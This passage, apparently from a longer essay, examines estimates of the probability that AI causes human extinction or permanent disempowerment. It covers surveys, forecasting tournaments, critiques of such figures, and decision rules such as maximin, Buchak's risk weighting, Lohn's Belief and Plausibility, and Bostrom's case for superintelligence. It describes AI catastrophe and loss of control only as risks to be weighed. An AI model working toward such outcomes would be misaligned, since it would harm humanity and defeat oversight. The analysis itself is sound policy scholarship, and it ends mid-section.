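The most quoted surveys come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

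AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. On the same question, the median was now 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

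The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. If many people answer in round numbers, a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. So the new edition is weak evidence that researchers became twice as worried.

A response rate of 10 per cent leaves more room for error. The 51 per cent who gave a p(doom) of at least 10 per cent amount to about 760 people, out of nearly 20,000 invited. Worried people may have been keener to answer, but nobody knows whether they were. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. They could compare groups only by characteristics they could observe, such as a researcher's field, and not by the p(doom) of people who never replied. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies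 now publish less at the venues used to choose whom to invite.

The effect of self-selection is easier to see in a smaller survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, so their answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

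Small changes to a question can also change the answers a lot. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, their answers implied an even chance by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events differ somewhat, but a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. Their views on extinction are probably even less settled, since they have probably thought about it less than about automation.

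### Forecasters who had months to argue

A survey respondent may spend only a minute on the question, but in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and paid participants for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider it the best exercise of its kind, although they distrust the results.

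The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Members of each group also disagreed with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds.

The institute later had forecasters who were worried about AI debate at length with sceptical ones, but neither side moved far towards the other. Narayanan and Kapoor report that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. Differences in information should have narrowed as the two sides talked, but someone who expects societies to notice dangers in time can hear every argument about AI and still think people will probably cope. The two sides agreed more about the harm AI might do over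 the longer run, so the sceptics were not simply dismissing the technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel it questioned in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an event that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. The experts answered separately for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

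| Median expert's probability of the catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Neither row is a p(doom) in the usual sense, because each assumes a particular future. To get an overall figure, an expert would also have to say how likely each future was. The institute instead asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that the world resembled the rapid scenario. The average expert predicted 23 per cent, which the institute initially reported as the chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was sure that progress would fall just short of the rapid scenario might still expect a quarter of her colleagues to choose it. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out, according to a note on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

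### The same number for different events

Several recent estimates are at or above 10 per cent, which makes them look like confirmation of one another. They refer to different things:

| Estimate | Event | Period | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic: more than 10% | Human extinction | The next ten years | None stated |
| AI Impacts survey, median: 10% | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | No limit | None stated |
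| Carlsmith, revised: more than 10% | Permanent loss of power to AI that seeks it | By 2070 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert: 10% | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a figure that is even easier to misread. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. A million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a very expensive software failure could qualify without damaging humanity's future.

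The time span of a forecast is just as easy to lose. Hubinger wrote of extinction within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in its text, but the summary above the article changes it to "this decade", which removes more than half the time. How much a longer span raises the figure depends on when someone expects the danger. If every decade carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be above 50 per cent. But someone who thinks the danger will come with the first superhuman systems and then pass would give almost the same figure for 2050 as for 2100.

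The choice of average matters too. Suppose five people give 0, 1, 5, 10 and 90 per cent. Their median is 5 per cent, but their mean is 21 because the 90 pulls it up. The AI Impacts mean exceeds the median for the same reason. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 survey's median of 5 per cent as the mean, which was actually more than three times as high.

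Another average is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For 0.25 and 12 per cent, the lower and upper quartiles of the estimates from the tournament's AI experts, the ordinary mean is 6.1 per cent and the geometric mean is 1.7 per cent. If we think one of these two estimates is right and have no idea which, our credence should be 6.1 per cent. If we think both are attempts to estimate the same quantity and tend to miss it by some factor, such as five times too high or too low, the geometric mean is the better guess. We can't tell from the estimates alone which is the case.

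### The case against using the figures in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They don't object to private forecasts, but they think governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict. If a government stops a company from releasing its AI model because the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, it should be able to say why the risk is 10 per cent. They examine three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic, and reject all of them.

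The first way to estimate a probability is induction from past cases, which works for insurers. A car insurer's estimate might change by perhaps 20 per cent with different records, which is accurate enough for its business. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

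Scientists can sometimes deduce an event's probability from a theory even when the event has never happened to us. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a large asteroid arrives, and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large it must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no similar theory of technological progress and government. Carlsmith's table has the form of a deduction, but every number in it is a personal judgement.

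That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's record on ordinary questions isn't enough reason to trust an estimate she can't explain, because it doesn't show whether she exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, while another knows it but never goes below 1 per cent, even when the truth is one in a million. They calculate that the first forecaster would be 95 per cent likely to have the better score only after about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another.

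These totals overstate the difficulty because they assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck in which events each person gets hides the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and 100,000 to 200,000 forecasts would be enough under the first rule. If all the events had true probabilities below 1 per cent, the number would fall to between 1,000 and 2,000. Researchers could run a test of that size to find out who habitually overstates rare dangers. It would not prove who was right about AI, because good judgement about floods and bank failures may not carry over to superintelligence.

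Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule carries an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so forecasters have a reason to err upwards. Once a median has been in the news, others may use it as the starting point for their own estimates.

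Kauk found what looks like an extreme case of this last problem when he asked 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence. Agreement among people also adds less than it seems to if they have read the same polls.

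A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem. A p(doom) usually includes a guess about what people will do to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose an astronomer sees an asteroid on course for Earth and is sure that we will deflect it. Her probability of disaster is close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Similarly, someone may have a low p(doom) because she expects governments to regulate AI strictly. A government needs one estimate of the risk with a given measure and another without it, but the surveys collect neither.

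### Why forecasters still want numbers

Some defenders of forecasting reply that people can predict unique events. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34 per cent. By 11 February they had raised it to 70 per cent, while some commentators still wrote that there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The invasion was unique, but forecasters could draw on other wars and on reports of troops at the border, and they learned the result within weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities. The Ukraine example doesn't answer their objection that forecasters have no comparable evidence about AI extinction.

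Forecasters can build a record on nearer questions about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. The median answers were between three and four hours, and anyone will be able to check them against the result. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of this sort. A person who has repeatedly misjudged the pace of AI deserves less trust when she says that dangerous systems are far away. But a good record on the pace of progress is only modest evidence of good judgement about whether people will keep control of AI.

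A better argument for numbers is that they make disagreements and mistakes visible. Two people may both call a risk "small" when one means 5 per cent and the other means one in a million. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor use her remark to show that numbers confuse policymakers. It also shows that numbers can clarify, because without the figure nobody would have noticed how much risk she considered compatible with optimism.

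Numbers can also expose a contradiction within one person's beliefs. Suppose a woman puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She would raise this to one in a thousand if an AI cyberattack blacked out the whole country, and she gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. Those last two figures imply a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated total, so she has to change at least one of her numbers. If she had only called the risk "negligible", she might never have noticed the problem. But she could remove the contradiction and still be wrong about the danger.

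The remaining reply is that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. Carlsmith writes that our actions often express "bets" about the future even when we make no explicit forecast. A government that rejects an expensive safeguard, for example, seems to have judged the risk too small to justify the cost. That inference holds if the government compared the cost with expected losses, but it may have followed a rule that doesn't use probabilities, in which case its decision wouldn't reveal one.

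But the reply does count against Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy advice. Their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction is also a forecast with no past cases or tested theory behind it. They decline to discuss why the estimates might be too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom must prove their case. This view about the burden of proof gives us no reason to think that the risk is small, and nobody can assure the public that the risk is negligible if nobody can estimate it.

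How much the forecasters' disagreement matters for a decision depends on the probability at which someone would act. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of extinction this century is above one in 10,000. The median superforecaster estimate of 0.38 per cent is 38 times that level, and the median AI expert estimate is higher still, so people who accept either figure can support the safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor could object only if they thought both groups' estimates were far too high, and the biases they describe don't show an error of that size. If the safeguard is so costly that only a risk above 1 per cent would justify it, the two medians fall on opposite sides of that threshold, and no survey or tournament so far gives a good reason to choose one over the other. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would be among the most expensive precautions ever taken, so the case for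 it is much more likely to depend on the disagreement that the forecasters could not resolve.

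## What should be chosen when probabilities are missing or disputed?

Suppose a government must decide whether to let companies build a powerful AI system now or make them wait ten years for more safety research. Building is worth 100 if it succeeds and −10,000 if it ends in catastrophe, and waiting is worth 60. The numbers are fictional, and only their proportions matter. Success is somewhat better than waiting, and catastrophe is far worse than either.

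| | If the system would be safe | If the system would cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Wait | 60 | 60 |

If p is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of building is 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p, or 100 − 10,100p. This exceeds 60, the value of waiting, only if p is below 40 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.4 per cent. Building has an expected value of 61.6 at 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament, and −203 at the AI experts' 3 per cent. So a government that trusts the superforecasters should build and one that trusts the experts should wait, even if both governments assign the same value to each outcome.

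The threshold is the gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from catastrophe, both measured against waiting. Here the gain is 40 and the loss is 10,060. If the government rated catastrophe at −1,000, the threshold would be 3.6 per cent and it should build under either forecast. At −1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.004 per cent and it should wait under either forecast.

### Choosing without an agreed probability

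Under maximin, the government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Building could bring −10,000 and waiting brings 60, so it waits. It doesn't need to know how likely the catastrophe is, but this also means it would wait even if the chance were one in a trillion, or if success were worth a million. In everyday life this would be absurd. A woman who used maximin would refuse to cross a quiet road to collect a fortune if she thought nothing as bad as a fatal accident could happen at home.

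Minimax regret takes account of missed opportunities. An option's regret is how far its outcome falls short of the best the government could have achieved in the same circumstances. Waiting has a regret of 40 if the system would have been safe, and building has a regret of 10,060 if the system turns out to be catastrophic. The government picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smaller, so it waits. If success were worth more than 10,120, waiting would have the greater possible regret and the government would build. Under maximin, it would still wait, however much success was worth.

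A third rule uses a range of probabilities. The government might decide that the evidence fits any probability from 0.38 to 3 per cent. It then finds each option's lowest expected value within that range and chooses the option for which this value is highest. The lowest value is −203 for building and 60 for waiting, so it again waits. Unlike the other two rules, this one responds to evidence about how likely the catastrophe is. If research narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 0.38 per cent, the lowest expected value of building would be 61.6 and the government would build.

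### What if waiting is dangerous too?

All three rules favour waiting, partly because its value is guaranteed in the example. Suppose waiting could also end in a catastrophe worth −10,000, perhaps because an engineered virus kills everyone before there is an AI that could have helped stop it. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin would no longer decide between them.

A natural way to break the tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes, which are 100 for building and 60 for waiting, so the government should build. Minimax regret also favours building. The greatest regret from building is still 10,060, but the greatest regret from waiting is now 10,100, which occurs if waiting proves catastrophic and building would have been safe. Two rules that seemed very cautious now favour building because of a 40-point difference, even if a catastrophe from building is ten thousand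 times more likely than one from waiting.

Dismissing a one-in-a-million danger from waiting as too unlikely to count is sensible, but it requires a probability. In the new case, expected value favours building unless its probability of catastrophe exceeds that of waiting by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The range rule also gives an answer. If the probability of catastrophe is between 0.38 and 3 per cent for building and between 0 and 1 per cent for waiting, the lowest expected values are −203 and about −41 respectively, so the government waits.

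### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Few defenders of maximin think people should always use it. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument for using it in special circumstances. He imagined people choosing between two sets of basic principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. One set guarantees everyone an acceptable life, while the other might leave some people with an intolerable one. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) explains that Rawls thought maximin was rational here because the people cannot estimate their chances, cannot reverse their choice, and are guaranteed an acceptable life if they choose the first set.

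Stephen Gardiner adapted this argument to precaution. His *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004) limits the core of the precautionary principle to cases that meet three conditions: decision-makers lack relevant probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, they care little for the potential gains, and they face unacceptable outcomes. In a 2006 article he added that only realistic outcomes count, so that nobody can block a project by inventing a disaster. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* sets out the same conditions for a new technology, editing genes that people pass on to their children.

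Gardiner's main example was climate change. He argues that some possible results are catastrophic and that nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. He cites an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2 per cent of world production, and quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that a permanent loss of that size would delay the doubling of average American income from 2060 to 2062. Someone could easily care little about gaining those two years if the alternative might be a ruined climate.

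AI development clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, since human extinction is one of them. It also seems to meet the condition about probabilities. *AI under great uncertainty* argues that policy decisions about AI are generally decisions under great uncertainty, and the tournament's two medians differ by a factor of eight. But a doubtful probability can still be good enough for a particular decision. If a safeguard is so cheap that it is worth adopting on either median, for example, the government doesn't need maximin to choose it.

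The condition that we care little for the potential gains is much harder to meet. A healthy thirty-year-old might not mind getting the benefits of advanced AI ten years late, but a woman with a fatal disease that AI might help to cure could die during the delay, and it is implausible that she cares little for the gains. Gardiner words the condition more loosely when he applies it to the climate, saying that we might care little for the gains "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs". On that reading AI development meets the condition, but so does almost anything else, because hardly any benefit is large compared with extinction. On the stricter reading, many people would reasonably deny that AI development meets it.

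If a "realistic" catastrophe means one that is "not too improbable", people have to agree on a minimum probability, which brings back the dispute that maximin was meant to avoid. If it means one where there are positive grounds for believing in the danger, Gardiner's condition is close to Jonas's and has the same gap.

Steigleder and colleagues think this approach fails for climate policy because real decisions differ from the one Rawls described. Rawls could stipulate one decision-maker with two clear options, but actual governments face voters who may replace them with opponents of any climate policy, and industries that may move to countries with weaker rules. Nobody knows in enough detail how a world energy system without carbon emissions would work, and the measures for creating one also carry serious risks.

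The same objection applies to the invented choice about AI. "Wait" was a single option worth 60, but that value assumes a worldwide agreement that holds, and no government can make the whole world wait. If one country stops its companies while others keep building, it may lose the benefits and still suffer the catastrophe, so its worst outcome is no better than if it had built. Maximin may therefore be useless to a government that can only choose for itself, even if Gardiner's conditions are met.

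*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single decision rule captures precaution, and describes several practices from navigation that together do better. A captain in thick fog can slow down, post a lookout and sound the horn rather than stay in port or sail at full speed. A government can likewise require companies to test smaller AI systems first and stop if the results are bad. This helps only if the tests reveal the danger while there is still time to stop, which is one of the things in dispute about AI.

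### Is a probability ever missing?

According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, the philosopher Dominic Roser argues that the distinction between having probabilities and lacking them makes no practical difference, so we don't need special rules for cases where they are missing. He thinks we almost always have some degree of belief, and that we should use even a poorly supported one if it is the best available.

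A hiker in unfamiliar country has to cross a river before dark by one of two bridges. She has no statistics about either, but the planks of one look rotten. Although her estimate of the danger is very rough, she would be foolish to ignore it and treat the bridges alike just because she might drown at either.

This is a good objection to maximin. A government that uses maximin ignores everything people know about how likely the outcomes are, including the fact that neither group in the tournament thought an AI catastrophe was as unlikely as one in a trillion. The objection does not commit Roser to expected value, and he thinks we should follow precautionary intuitions even when we have probabilities.

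Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, shows how a decision-maker could do that. In her example, a person values success in music at 10, success in law at 1, and failure in either career at 0. She has a 10 per cent chance of success in music and a 99 per cent chance in law. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. Yet it seems reasonable for her to prefer law, because she has only one life and would probably fail if she chose music. Buchak therefore lets cautious people give better outcomes less weight than their probability. If this person weights success by the square of its probability, music is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and law is worth about 0.98.

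A government can treat the choice about AI in the same way. It starts with the value of the worst outcome of building, −10,000, and adds the 10,100-point difference between success and catastrophe, multiplied by the square of the probability of success. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.38 per cent, building comes to about 23, well below the 60 for waiting. So a government this cautious should wait whether it trusts the superforecasters or the experts. Under maximin it would wait however small the risk, but under this rule it should wait only if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.2 per cent, half the threshold under expected value.

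Squaring is only an illustration, and Buchak thinks people may reasonably differ in how cautious they are. These differences matter little when a gamble is repeated many times. A thousand coin tosses that each pay $10 for heads and nothing for tails will pay about $5,000 in total, so even a cautious person should prefer them to a certain $4,000. She may still prefer a certain $4 to a single toss. An AI catastrophe resembles the single toss because humanity would not get another try.

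Buchak adds a moral principle for choices that affect other people. If we don't know how much risk they would accept, we should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She uses this principle to argue for costly climate policies even if the risk of disaster is fairly small. It applies at least as well to building an AI that could kill people who had no say in the matter. But excessive caution is unreasonable too. In her view, a person with a 98 per cent chance of becoming a successful musician would be too timid if she chose law instead. The principle therefore still depends on probabilities, and people who disagree about them may still disagree about what to do.

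### Credences that are not single numbers

One can accept most of what Roser says, including that people always have some opinion about how likely an event is, and still deny that the opinion has to be a single number. Imagine an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone who has to state a probability of drawing red will probably say one half for each. She bases her first answer on the known proportion of balls, but gives the second only because she has no reason to favor either color. Philosophers who believe in imprecise credences would describe her opinion about the second urn as a range of probabilities, which might run from 0 to 1.

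A defender of single numbers can answer that the difference between the urns will show up once she starts drawing. If she draws five red balls from the second urn, putting each back, she should expect the next ball to be red. If she does the same with the first urn, her probability of red should stay at one half. This is correct, but it doesn't help with a decision she has to make before drawing anything. At that point, someone who uses single numbers and expected value must treat bets on the two urns alike, while someone with imprecise credences can prefer the bet whose odds she knows.

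The reply fits p(doom) rather well. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, and it seems more honest to report that whole range than to pick one figure from it. In the invented choice, every probability in his range is above the threshold of 0.4 per cent, so the range would cause no difficulty. If a range straddled the threshold, a government could compare options by their lowest expected values. Carter and Peterson cite the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Isaac Levi for related decision rules.

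But the government still has to choose the range, and under this rule the decision depends on the most pessimistic estimate in it. If the government includes Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent, the lowest expected value of building is nearly −10,000, however many lower estimates it also includes. If it extends the range to 100 per cent, it is using maximin. It therefore has to exclude estimates with too little support. That is easier than finding the one correct probability, but people who disagree about AI will also disagree about which estimates to exclude.

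### Lohn's alternative to p(doom)

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes a way for experts to report how much they don't know. Lohn uses the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Whether they roll a star depends partly on luck and partly on what is on the other three sides.

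Lohn separates three questions that a single probability combines, using the example of a six-sided die with three sides hidden. One visible side has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which he calls Belief. The other two visible sides have no star, which leaves four that do or could, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. A reader who has to estimate a probability might assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures her ignorance. If she saw all six sides, both would equal the probability.

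Applied to AI, the method divides an expert's opinion into certainty of catastrophe, certainty of safety, and ignorance, which add up to 100 per cent. Two experts could both report a p(doom) of 25 per cent and mean different things. One might be 25 per cent certain of catastrophe and 75 per cent certain of safety. The other might be 0.1 per cent certain of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certain of safety and 99.6 per cent ignorant. For the second expert, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7 per cent.

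Lohn also shows that experts with very different probabilities could have the same Belief. In one study, forecasters who were worried about AI put the risk of extinction at 25 per cent and sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. Both groups could have a Belief of only 0.05 per cent but differ in how strong they think the case against catastrophe is. The mathematics allows this, but Lohn thinks, from the arguments the forecasters gave, that they probably differed in Belief as well. The calculation assumes that what the experts don't know would divide for and against catastrophe in the same proportion as what they do know, which is doubtful for someone who knows almost nothing relevant.

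In his worked example, one expert is 15 per cent confident of catastrophe and another is 20 per cent confident. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85 and 80 per cent mean:

| What the rest of each expert's opinion means | Combined Belief in catastrophe | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe (Dempster's rule) | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe (Yager's rule) | 3% | 32% |
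| Certainty of no catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | About 8% | About 58% |

In the first row, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, so their partial evidence for it accumulates and the combined Belief is higher than either expert's own. In the second and third rows, Lohn multiplies the experts' certainties. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 3 per cent, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 68 per cent. They contradict each other in the remaining 29 per cent. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so the weight on catastrophe rises from 3 per cent to 3 ÷ 71, or 4.2 per cent. Under Yager's rule, she counts the contradiction as ignorance.

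These calculations also assume that the experts are independent. If both have read the same articles, their agreement should not count twice. Lohn recommends a different method for such cases, which gives a result between their opinions. With that method, Belief for the two experts in the last row falls from about 8 to 5 per cent. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so the lower figure would usually be fairer.

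Lohn admits that the choice of method can lead to strange results and that no method is always best. He also concedes that experts may be no better at stating Belief and Plausibility than at stating probabilities, since both are attempts to quantify what nobody knows. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can justify the figures applies to these answers too, but a policymaker would at least learn how much of an expert's p(doom) rests on evidence.

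He gives no rule for turning the answers into a decision, though he suggests that high Plausibility figures might lead governments to act more aggressively. But a disaster that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100 per cent, because there is no evidence against it, so a government that acted on Plausibility alone would be acting on mere possibilities. A follower of Jonas should pay more attention to Belief, which is above zero only if there is some evidence that the catastrophe would happen.

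### A gamble or an operation?

Lohn and Roser disagree about how to describe what we know, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, depends much more on what is at stake. Jonas forbade anyone to stake humanity's existence on an improvement. In a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore argues that delay means more deaths and that waiting is not a safe option.

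His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, which would give people about 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the probability of catastrophe. This is true for any p below about 97 per cent. Jack Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 445* (2026), summarises the paper as accepting a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, which greatly understates the claim.

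The threshold in the invented choice was 0.4 per cent, but Bostrom's is 97 per cent under the same formula. He measures the gain as 1,360 extra years for each person and the loss as 40, so the threshold is 1,360 ÷ 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 20 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. If extinction were a hundred times as great a loss as success would be a gain, the threshold would be about 1 per cent. Someone who measures the gain or loss differently could therefore agree with Bostrom about every probability and still reject his conclusion.

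With Bostrom's figures, minimax regret also comes to favour launching, because a person who launches could lose at most 40 years, whereas if she waits she could miss 1,360. Only maximin still favours waiting, but by Gardiner's conditions she should not use it, because she cares a great deal about the gains.

Bostrom gets such a small loss by counting only people who are alive now, whose lives extinction would cut short, and leaving out the generations who would never be born. In a foreword to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he set aside the view that aims to minimise the risk of extinction, and that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

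Jonas would object to the comparison with surgery. The patient in Bostrom's example risks her own life and can refuse the operation, but the builders of superintelligence would be risking everyone's life. More importantly, Jonas wanted to protect the continuation of human life, which mortality doesn't threaten because new people have always taken the place of those who died. Mortality is terrible for those who suffer it, but ending it would not fall under his exception for averting the greatest evil.

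Bostrom says that humanity already faces some risk of extinction from other causes, that this risk will probably grow with new technologies, and that superintelligence might reduce it. If the other dangers were serious enough, building superintelligence could be a way to save humanity, which Jonas would have to take seriously. But Bostrom would need a different calculation to show this, because the 97 per cent comes from longer lives and doesn't include an estimate of how much superintelligence would reduce the risk of extinction.

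Even on his own terms, Bostrom sometimes favours waiting. Humanity might delay launch if researchers were quickly making AI safer, just as the heart patient might wait if a better surgeon were about to arrive. In his models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero if the initial risk is low. If the risk is extremely high and safety work is achieving nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Under many of the assumptions he tries, he recommends reaching the required capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

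Bostrom's figures can support more delay than his title might suggest. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the aim is for as many people now alive as possible to reach the new era. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's timing model makes waiting look worse if it uses his average of 40 remaining years of life. The model assumes a constant death rate, and that average implies a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, more than three times the actual rate. The difference would matter less over a long delay, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they grow old.

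Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning and someone who follows Jonas could both support a pause while safety research is making good progress, but they would disagree once progress slowed. Bostrom's reasoning favors launching when another year of delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented, even if a considerable risk of extinction remained. A follower of Jonas would still see a reason not to launch if there were good grounds for believing the danger remained, regardless of the deaths in the meantime.

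## Is precaution about AI catastrophe a version of Pascal's wager?

Jonas would hold back from a technology that might destroy humanity, however much good it promised and however doubtful the danger. Some critics think this resembles the argument for believing in God that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal made in the seventeenth century. Pascal's argument has well-known faults, and precaution about AI may share them if it has the same structure.

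### Pascal's wager

Pascal argued that a person who is unsure whether God exists should try to believe, for example by taking part in religious rituals. If God exists, the believer gains eternal happiness, which Pascal counted as infinitely good. If God doesn't exist, she loses only some finite pleasures. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so trying to believe has infinite expected value even if she thinks there is only one chance in a million that God exists.

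In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, an early workshop draft on climate policy, Rendall (2017) credits Pascal with one sound insight, that what we should do depends on more than what is most likely to be true. Suppose a doctor can treat a patient's acne with either of two drugs. The first will relieve it without curing it. The second has a 90 per cent chance of curing it and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The second would probably turn out better, but the doctor should prescribe the first.

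The wager fails for other reasons. Pascal considered only one God, but there might be a god who sends Christians to hell for worshipping a rival, or one who rewards atheists for their honesty. Believing in Pascal's God then carries a chance of infinite punishment as well as infinite reward. Pascal can't reply that these other gods are much less likely than his, because multiplying infinity by a smaller probability doesn't make it smaller.

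Infinite values are a problem for the wager even if only one God is possible. Rendall cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who imagines someone ignoring the wager and going out for a hamburger. She still has a small chance of coming to believe in God one day and gaining infinite happiness, so going out for the hamburger has infinite expected value too. If every act has infinite expected value, she can't use expected value to choose between them.

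### The mugger

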